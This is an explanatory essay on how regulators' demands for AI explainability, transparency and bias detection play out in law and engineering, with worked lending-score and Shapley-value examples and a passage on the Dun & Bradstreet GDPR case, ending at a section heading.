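# How Regulators' Demands for Explainability, Transparency, Trustworthiness and Bias Detection Shape AI Systems

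## What governments ask of AI systems, and what the words mean

Banks, employers and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Governments have responded with measures ranging from non-binding declarations to laws with fines, and most of these include the same four demands: explainability, transparency, trustworthiness and bias detection.

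Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, what it is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. Explainability means being able to give a person true, understandable reasons for a particular output, such as the refusal of a loan. Policy texts call a system trustworthy if it is reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable and fair. Bias detection means looking for systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them. It mainly concerns protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination.

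The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries, deliberately defines AI systems broadly. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers any machine that works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. The OECD revised the definition in 2023, partly to make clear that it includes generative AI.

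The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an output and that developers usually fit to records of past cases. In a lending system, the inputs might be an applicant's income and missed payments, and the output a score that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Someone at the bank then picks a threshold, say 50 points, and the system approves everyone who scores at or above it. That person can change the threshold in a minute without changing the model. A language model, which generates text in reply to prompts, usually has no such threshold for a regulator to examine.

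### Six versions of the same list

The OECD's Recommendation has five principles, one of which covers both transparency and explainability. Governments that sign up make a political commitment, not a legally binding one. The latest version they have committed to is the OECD's May 2024 revision.

In the United States, the best-known list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, with harmful bias managed.

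The UK government published five principles in a 2023 white paper: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It gave them no statutory force. A parliamentary inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law "patchy and confused" and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

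South Korea's AI Basic Act is legally binding and has been in force since 22 January 2026. However, the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, describes a grace period of at least a year in which the Ministry of Science and ICT generally defers investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as a death.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms have applied to online services since 1 March 2022. Providers must tell users that an algorithm selects what they see, and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings.

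Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI.

So only three of the six instruments are binding, and each applies to different parties. The directive does not cover a Canadian bank's credit model. The bill that would have regulated AI in Canadian companies lapsed in January 2025 (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*).

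Park is mainly interested in a different division, between horizontal laws and context-specific ones. A horizontal law, such as the Korean Act or the EU AI Act, applies the same set of duties to many uses. Under the context-specific approach, which Park finds in the UK, Japan, China and US federal policy, regulators adapt each sector's rules or write rules for one application at a time. Park thinks horizontal laws tend to cause overregulation and duplication, because the harms AI causes differ between fields such as medicine and lending, and are mixed with each field's ordinary harms. The British committee has the opposite complaint. It heard evidence that the country has many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them, and concluded that people will be harmed by AI and find no way to get redress.

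Park objects to the cost and the committee to the gaps, and a country could easily have both problems. Korea's experience also shows that passing a single law leaves much to decide.

### How a principle reaches an engineer

Developers cannot implement "explainability" directly in code. Several parties have to interpret the term before it changes anything in a system. The Korean rule on explanations is a good example to trace because every stage of this process is documented.

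1. *Principle.* The OECD asks that people affected by an AI system get plain information on the factors and logic behind its output, "where feasible and useful".
2. *Legal duty.* Article 34 of the Korean Act obliges a company that provides high-impact AI to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. The duty reaches as far as is technically feasible.
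3. *Technical standard.* A standard or guideline turns the duty into something a developer can check off. In Korea the ministry publishes the details and may recommend that companies follow them. A company that has taken equivalent measures, as a presidential decree defines them, counts as compliant.
4. *Test or document.* The company writes the explanation plan, and its engineers build whatever produces the reasons.
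5. *Evidence.* The company must keep documents that can verify what it did. The ministry can order corrections or suspend a service, and for some violations it can impose a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

The fine is small. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares it with EU penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A large company that takes Article 34 seriously is probably more worried about a suspension order than about the fine.

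The company must first decide whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm its decision. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives a two-part test. The system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must operate in one of the listed areas, which include energy supply, medical devices, and evaluations such as hiring and loan assessments.

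Many companies have found this hard to judge. The newspaper reporter 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, counted 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk for the Act up to September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned what counts as high-impact, together about seven in ten. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" impact is. Sun said that a question that decides whether the duties apply should be settled in binding law, where companies can predict the answer, rather than in a ministry notice.

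The transparency queries show how a guideline can change what engineers do even where the statute sets no specific rule. The Act requires AI businesses to indicate that content came from generative AI. The ministry's guideline lets them choose a visible mark or an invisible one, such as machine-readable metadata, but a company that picks the invisible mark must also tell the user at least once in words or by voice. Critics told 조 that this leaves little reason to use invisible marks. One lawyer pointed out that the Act does not distinguish between the two kinds, and argued that the duty should fall on model developers, who have the technical means to embed such a mark, rather than on every business that builds a service on their models. A bill to divide the duty that way was in committee in September. Lawyers were still raising this sort of problem in November. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서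 혼선* (김, 2026), an article on the technology site ZDNet Korea, reports that one lawyer at an event in Seoul criticised the Act for leaving it unclear who owes which duty.

Park attributes some of this to the drafting. The EU AI Act separates the organisation that develops a system from the one that uses it, but the Korean statute puts its duties on a single category, the "AI business operator", and leaves the ministry to distinguish the roles later.

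The fifth stage has hardly begun because of the grace period. The ministry has had few chances to say which explanation plans are good enough, and until it does, developers can only guess how much explanation is "technically feasible".

In Canada, a department with a project in scope fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, the impact and the data. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the answers add up to a score that sets an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high). Projects at level 2 or above must undergo peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments must publish the assessment, and at least a summary of the peer review, before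 a system launches. The public can therefore read this evidence without a regulator having to request it.

The directive also applies when a human makes the final decision, such as when software gives an immigration officer a score or just a summary of the applicant's file. It does not cover software that only checks whether an applicant is 18, where the regulations set that age, because the check does not replace anyone's judgment. It also excludes national security systems and pure experiments.

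Even so, Canada had trouble with the same word as everyone else. The directive promises people a "meaningful explanation" of decisions about them, but the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* concluded that nobody had made clear what that meant. In response, the 2023 amendments strengthened the measures on explanation and bias testing.

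As in the Korean example, legislators elsewhere have been quick to write duties, while technical standards have lagged. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, US states and Asia. It finds detailed requirements for the structure of a risk assessment but too little guidance on how to carry one out.

### Disclosing facts and explaining decisions

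Policy texts often put transparency and explainability under one heading. The OECD does too, but the four items it lists there are of different kinds. Two are facts about the system: what it can and cannot do, and that a person is dealing with it. The third is an account of what led to a particular output, and the fourth is information that helps a person challenge that output.

A bank could publish its training data, error rates and model name without telling a rejected applicant why it turned them down, or give the applicant an accurate reason and publish nothing. An auditor would need different evidence to check disclosures than to check reasons. A company usually discloses information in one document per system, which the auditor can compare with the company's records. It must give a reason for every decision, and to check one, the auditor has to know whether it reflects how the model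 reached that decision.

An accurate explanation of an output may require a different model, while a notice takes only a line of text. This difference probably explains why the OECD attaches the condition "where feasible and useful" only to the account of an output. Similarly, the Korean Act requires a company to give advance notice that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, whatever the state of the technology, but requires an explanation only so far as is feasible.

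NIST draws finer distinctions, using transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why, in the sense of what the output means to the person using it. NIST also warns that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, though either fault is harder to find in an opaque one. Engineers mostly use "interpretable" differently, to describe a model simple enough in form that a person can read its workings directly. That sense is more useful for working out what somebody has to build.

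Who receives the information also matters. Park objects that Korea's notice requirements protect "users" but not the people a decision affects. When an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the user can be the employer, who already knows about the software. Park sees only one Korean provision as protecting affected people, the assessment of impacts on fundamental rights, and the Act only requires companies to "endeavour" to carry it out. Park adds that what makes an explanation useful depends on the setting. A rejected borrower needs the criteria for the decision, while safety standards, test protocols and incident logs are more informative for a power plant's control system.

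Engineers can offer three main kinds of explanation for a decision about an individual. A loan application shows how they differ. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income and 4 for every year in the current job, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant who earns €30,000, has held the job for three years and has missed two payments scores 60 + 12 − 30 = 42, so the lender refuses the loan.

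An interpretable model's rules are its explanation, since anyone who has them can redo the sum, as here. Such a model can be less accurate, and NIST notes that organisations may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability.

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, usually by comparison with a reference case. If the lender's reference applicant earns €33,000, has five years in the job and has missed no payments, the reference score is 86. Our applicant scores 44 points lower, of which 30 come from missed payments, 8 from the shorter time in the job and 6 from income. The division is exact when the score is a simple sum. In a complex model, the effect of one input depends on the others, and a common solution is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that input is added, taken over every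 possible order of adding the inputs.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored 57 and got the loan. An income of €34,000 would also have been enough, giving a score of exactly 50. Both explanations are true, and the lender chooses which one to give the applicant. Neither reveals the formula, which helps the lender protect trade secrets but is of little use to an auditor.

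It is harder to check whether the reasons are true when the model is complex, because the explanation then comes from a second procedure that engineers run on top of the model. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) collects some of the known failures. Researchers have built models that make biased predictions and still yield harmless-looking Shapley explanations. LIME, another popular method, uses random variations to fit a simple model around a single prediction, so two runs can give the same person different reasons. Owning explanation software therefore doesn't show that a company's explanations are correct.

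### Four measures of bias, one lender

NIST sorts bias into three categories: systemic bias, which exists in institutions and society; computational and statistical bias, which can come from an unrepresentative sample, for instance; and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people read and use a system's output. All three can arise without any prejudice. Deleting a protected characteristic from the data does not necessarily remove bias, because a permitted input such as a postcode may be a proxy for that characteristic, meaning that it carries much of the same information.

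Since the origin is hard to see, regulators and engineers usually look at results, which they can do in several ways. Another invented lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Of these, 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan. The lender approves 60 people in group A, of whom 54 repay, and 30 in group B, of whom 27 repay.

| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
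|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approvals among all applicants | 60 of 100 = 60% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| True positive rate | Approvals among those who would repay | 54 of 60 = 90% | 27 of 30 = 90% |
| Precision | Repayers among those with approval | 54 of 60 = 90% | 27 of 30 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Approvals among those who would not repay | 6 of 40 = 15% | 3 of 70 = 4.3% |

Group B gets loans half as often as group A, which looks like a serious problem. Its impact ratio, the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.5. The lender can correctly reply that creditworthy people have the same 90% chance of a loan in either group, and that an approval predicts repayment equally well in both.

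The effect of a false positive depends on what the system is used for. For this lender, a false positive is a loan to someone who does not repay it, so group A's higher rate means that a larger share of its bad risks get loans. In a search for benefit fraud, a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion, so the group with the higher rate has grounds for complaint.

The measures also differ in the data they require. For all four, the lender has to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. The selection rate otherwise requires only a list of decisions, which makes it easy for a regulator to calculate. Precision can be calculated only after the loans have been repaid or have defaulted. The true positive and false positive rates depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. We know this in our example, but a real lender has to estimate it, so people can challenge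 the result by disputing the estimate.

Some kinds of unfairness fall outside all four. NIST's example is a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable values to human judgment in each setting. If a law requires this lender to test for bias but doesn't specify which metrics to use, the lender can choose the true positive rate and precision and truthfully report no difference between the groups on either.

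## US credit law: giving a rejected borrower the reasons

American lenders had to explain their refusals decades before they used machine learning. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other characteristics, and gave applicants a right to know why a lender had turned them down. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Congress later transferred that job to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reissued the rules as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

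The duty applies whenever a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account or worsening one customer's terms. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

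According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the notice is meant to make discrimination harder to carry out and easier to find, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant over missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, the applicant learns that the file contains an error. This only works if the lender gives the real reason, because a plausible but wrong one would lead the applicant to check the wrong record.

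The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, contains most of the practical detail. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence."

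A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they relied on and the key factors that lowered it. Lenders cannot use that list as the reasons ECOA requires, because it explains the score, which may be only one of several causes of the refusal.

### How a scorecard supplies the reasons

A points-based scorecard gives each factor its own number of points, so a lender can find the principal reasons for a rejection by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from an average. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can use the average among applicants who narrowly passed or the average among all applicants. Either way, the factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons.

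The invented lender that refused an applicant with 42 points, 8 short of its threshold of 50, can serve as an example. Suppose its records show these averages:

| Factor | This applicant | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 56 | 84 |
| Time in job | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −18 | −12 |
| Total | 42 | 52 | 92 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, this person scored 12 points lower on missed payments and 2 points lower on time in the job, but better than average on income. The notice would give missed payments as the main reason and would not mention income. Compared with all applicants, the person scored 24 points lower on income, 18 lower on missed payments and 8 lower on time in the job, so the notice would give income as the main reason.

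So even when a model is simple enough to check by hand, which reason counts as the principal one can depend on the method used to identify it. The commentary accepts either method, and any other that gives "substantially similar" results to one of them. Because the two methods can disagree, it is hard to say how similar the results have to be.

The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage but a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both. A lender therefore has to record the stage at which each application failed.

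### The circulars on complex models, and what is left of them

None of this accounts for a model with hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another. In such a model, "short credit history" has no fixed number of points to compare with an average.

The CFPB addressed this problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, notes that this includes "black-box" models so opaque that the lender itself cannot identify the reasons. In effect, the circular limits how lenders can design their models.

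Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and many lenders tick boxes on them. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB warned that a lender may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is not listed. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that profession matters because of future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The bureau was particularly concerned about data from outside the credit file, because borrowers have no way of guessing that a lender uses it.

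In a later special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights*, the bureau also addressed how lenders derive reasons from machine-learning models. A legal commentary on LexBlog called the edition the clearest direction so far on the subject.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Both appear in the bureau's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents and advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using them in court.

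The duty to give reasons did not change, since it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The bureau had stated in the 2023 circular that such documents impose no legal requirements on anyone outside it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, another law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The best known removes disparate impact from the regulation, and none concerns refusal notices. Lenders and borrowers no longer have the bureau's published view of the hard cases. A court could still find that "insufficient projected income" is the wrong reason to give someone who was refused because of their profession, but it would have to reach that conclusion from the regulation.

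A trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a CFPB "Circular 2026-03" dated 5 May 2026, under which lenders that use complex algorithms remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. This description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, and the numbers differ by one digit, so the column may well be describing the older circular under the wrong number and date. Citing "Circular 2026-03" as new federal guidance would be unwise.

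Bank supervisors have been cautious too. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the current US administration's term for AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners are to look harder at uses with more serious consequences, however simple or sophisticated the model is.

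Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's AI guidance does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. US law already gives borrowers most of the guarantee. The audits would add more, because a rejected applicant who receives four short reasons cannot tell whether they are true.

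### Shapley values by hand

Lenders with complex models need something to take the place of the scorecard's points, and lawyers and engineers often suggest Shapley values. Law360's *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black Box AI In Financial Services*, for example, proposes a separate model that uses them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A small invented model with two inputs shows what the method does. The inputs are the length of an applicant's credit history and card use, meaning how much of their card limit they have borrowed. The model gives these scores:

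| | Long history | Medium history | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 700 | 660 | 650 |
| High card use | 660 | 600 | 580 |

A scorecard with separate points for each input could not produce this table, because going from a long history to a short one lowers the score by 50 points when card use is low and by 80 when it is high.

The applicant has a short history and high card use, and scores 580. Start with the 700 case as the reference, so that there are 120 lost points to explain. One way to get from 700 to 580 is to change the history first, which lowers the score from 700 to 650, and then the card use, which lowers it from 650 to 580. On this route history costs 50 points and card use 70. On the other route, card use changes first and costs 40 points (700 to 660), and then history costs 80 (660 to 580). The Shapley value is the average over both routes:

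- history: (−50 − 80) / 2 = −65
- card use: (−70 − 40) / 2 = −55

The two add up to −120, as they should, and the main reason for the low score is the short history.

If the same applicant is instead compared with someone who has low card use and a medium history, and who scores 660, there are 80 points to explain. If history changes first, the score falls by 10 points (660 to 650), and the change in card use then lowers it by 70. If card use changes first, the score falls by 60 (660 to 600), and the change in history then lowers it by 20. The averages are −15 for history and −65 for card use, so card use is now the main reason by a wide margin, although the model and the applicant are the same as before.

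It might seem that a lender could settle the matter by always comparing with someone who just passed. Suppose the threshold is 660. Two kinds of applicant score exactly 660, and the second kind has a long history and high card use:

| Reference case | Reference score | History | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low card use, long history | 700 | −65 | −55 |
| Low card use, medium history | 660 | −15 | −65 |
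| High card use, long history | 660 | −80 | 0 |

Against the second kind, the applicant's card use is no worse than theirs, and history accounts for all 80 points. The lender could average over everyone who just passed, as the commentary suggests for scorecards. If the two kinds were equally common, history would account for −47.5 points and card use for −32.5. But the result depends on who applies. If two thirds of those who just passed had low card use and a medium history, card use would be the main reason again.

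Each of these lists correctly divides a difference in scores, but the choice matters to the borrower. An applicant told "high card use" can act on it, because most people can pay down a card within months, while building a long credit history takes years. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to prefer reasons that people can act on.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs in a real model. Two inputs can be changed in two orders, but ten can be changed in more than 3.6 million. The Shapley formula reduces the work by grouping the orders according to which inputs have already changed, which leaves 1,024 combinations for ten inputs but over a billion for thirty. Faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees. For other models, the software has to estimate the values, usually by sampling, and the ranking of two reasons with similar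 values can depend on the sample.

Engineers must also decide what value an input takes while it is "missing", before its turn comes. In the example, it took the reference applicant's value. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, gives a version of the formula in which missing inputs take values typical of people who share the known ones. This version can create a legal problem, although it sounds more realistic. For example, a model might give a score of 700 for low card use and 600 for high, and not use credit history. If half of all applicants have high card use, the average score is 650. But if 90% of applicants with a short credit history have high card use, their average is 610.

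For example, an applicant with a short credit history and high card use might score 600 on a model that uses only card use. If history is considered first, it lowers the expected score from 650 to 610. If it is considered after card use, it changes nothing, because card use has already determined the score. History therefore gets an average of −20, and card use gets the remaining −30. A lender that listed history as a reason would go against the commentary, which allows only factors that the system actually scored. Filling in missing inputs from a reference applicant avoids this, but the software may then evaluate the model on combinations of inputs that hardly any real person has, where the model's scores mean little.

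### Testing the explanation tools

A lender that buys explanation software usually inherits several such choices. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues examined the consequences by interviewing 25 data scientists and running six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets, one of them a set of German credit records. One of their measures, which is easy to apply to a refusal notice, is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If two methods each pick four reasons and agree on three, the agreement is 75%. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists had no principled way to decide between them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a review of how laws use such tools, also cites research that found disagreement and confusion among the data scientists who work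 with them.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The lists in the six-score example differ because each is the answer to a different question. Two runs of a single tool, such as LIME, can also disagree about the same applicant, but a lender cannot justify that disagreement in the same way.

The largest test aimed at lenders is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a project with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre for financial technology. The team built underwriting models for the test, ranging from simple to complex. According to FinRegLab, the team then applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools, and checked whether they produced consistent results for the same questions about the same models. Some tools were good at finding the inputs behind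 a refusal, even in complex models, but no tool was best for every task a regulator might set.

This suggests that lenders can get usable reasons from a complex model, provided that somebody has tested the explanation tool on that model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) similarly advises lenders to validate each explanation technique in the context where they use it.

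One way to test the tool is to change the inputs it names and see what happens to the score. For the applicant with 580 points, lowering card use alone raises the score to 650, while lengthening the history from short to medium raises it only to 600. This fits the explanation based on low card use and a medium history, which gave card use as the main reason. If the lender repeats the test for thousands of refused applicants and the named inputs move the score no more than randomly chosen ones do, the tool is not finding the reasons. Changing one input at a time misses cases where two inputs matter only in combination.

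After-the-fact explanations can also hide bias, and Popoola and Sheppard conclude that none of them can certify that a model is fair.

### What lenders change in the model itself

Engineers can make the reasons for a rejection easier to find when they design the model. The simplest step is to use fewer inputs. Lenders often have several versions of the same fact, such as card use last month, over three months and over a year, and a feature attribution divides their combined effect among them. If card use lowers an applicant's score by 66 points and the model has three near-identical versions of it, each may receive −22. Credit history, which lowers the score by 30 points, then tops the list of reasons, even though card use mattered more than twice as much. Removing two of the versions solves the problem, though it may make the model slightly less accurate.

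Another option is to keep all three and add up their attributions before ranking them. Lenders do this with a reason-code table, which assigns each input to a phrase for the notice. All three versions of card use might share the phrase "proportion of card limits in use". If the groups are too narrow, an important factor's attribution is split among its duplicates, and the factor can drop out of the top reasons. But the law requires specific reasons, and overly broad groups produce phrases like the "purchasing history" that the bureau objected to in 2023. Lenders also have to write a phrase for every input that could be a principal reason, which gives them an incentive to leave out data that would be embarrassing to name.

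FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats the methods for generating reasons separately from the wording of those reasons, which seems right because either can fail on its own. Liput adds that lenders should document how they turn a model's outputs into the phrases borrowers read, so that a reviewer can independently check the reasoning.

Engineers can also constrain the model so that each input can move the score in only one direction. More missed payments may then lower a score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Without this constraint, a model could penalise someone for having too few missed payments, if people with two in the data happened to repay slightly more often than people with one. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, points out that a lender's notice must name the input but need not explain how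 it contributed. This makes the constraint especially useful, because a borrower who reads only "missed payments" will assume that fewer would be better.

The constraint doesn't determine which reason comes first. The six-score model already meets it, since a shorter history and higher card use never raise the score, but the model's main reason still changed when the reference changed.

### Whether lenders need complex models at all

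Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks most of this effort addresses the wrong problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues for using models that people can read directly in decisions such as lending.

Part of the argument is that an explanation from a second procedure cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. So it must be wrong for some people. If a simple stand-in agrees with the complex model in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten may get an explanation that doesn't fit the decision, and nobody knows which one. This is a serious objection to using such explanations in a notice that the law requires to be accurate. It applies most directly to methods like LIME, which fit a simple stand-in model. Exactly computed Shapley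 values do describe the complex model accurately, but they condense it so much that two very different models can produce the same values.

Rudin also disputes the usual defense of black boxes, which is their accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful columns, as credit records do, Rudin argues that an interpretable model need not be less accurate. For most such problems, many different models predict about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it can take more work, and a company that sells predictions may prefer a model that competitors cannot copy. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked teams to build a black box from home-loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, after finding it about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

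Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. US credit law contains neither rule. Even under the 2022 circular, a lender only had to be able to produce accurate reasons, whether or not it could have used a simpler model.

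The most direct reply comes from companies that sell complex models. Zest AI (2025), whose software lenders use for underwriting, attributes the push for "so-called 'interpretable' models" to established firms trying to sway the industry. It accepts that some after-the-fact explanation methods are poor and can lead to inaccurate notices, but says its own method is different and reports an experiment in which it gave accurate reasons. Zest AI has a commercial interest in the result, so its experiment should count for less than an independent test. But its distinction between good and bad methods is fair, and the FinRegLab comparison, which included a Zest AI tool, supports it to some extent.

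A different reply is that the word "interpretable" overstates what these models offer. A scorecard is a simple sum, which is easy to read with eight factors but not with 300. Even when the formula is readable, the lender still chooses the comparison that determines the principal reason, as the example of the invented lender showed. But an examiner can repeat an interpretable model's calculation and get the same answer without having to trust an explanation tool.

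More recent evidence on accuracy favours Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. Like a scorecard, a generalised additive model adds up a value for each input. It reads each value off that input's own curve, which anyone can plot. After extensive tuning of all the models, the study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables.

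Public benchmark datasets tend to be small, though, while a large lender may have millions of past loans and far more inputs. It may also care about differences too small to matter in a benchmark. On $1 billion of lending, cutting the share of money lost to defaults by half a percentage point saves $5 million a year. A lender that finds such a gain with a complex model has an incentive to keep the model, and current law allows this as long as the reasons it gives rejected borrowers are specific and true. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least require the lender to measure and publish the gain.

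## The Dun and Bradstreet case: what counts as an explanation in European law

American lenders must send every rejected applicant their reasons or an offer to supply them, but in the European Union a person usually has to ask how an automated decision was made. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The GDPR does not define this phrase. AlgoSoc (2024), a research programme on algorithms and society, describes a long academic debate over whether it meant the reasons for a particular decision or only a general account of how the system works.

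The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) arose from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

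Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little beyond her score and that it had aggregated some of her socio-demographic data "in an equivalent way". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the score came about. The score also showed her to be an excellent credit risk, yet the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

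CK won that case but still got no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out what the company must disclose to her and appointed an expert to help. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value.

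To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted her to see other people's results. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an Advocate General's opinion advising the Court of Justice before its ruling, mentions at least 25 comparable profiles, with no names removed. This would have exposed the finances of at least 25 people to explain one person's score. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

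### Whose decision is a credit score?

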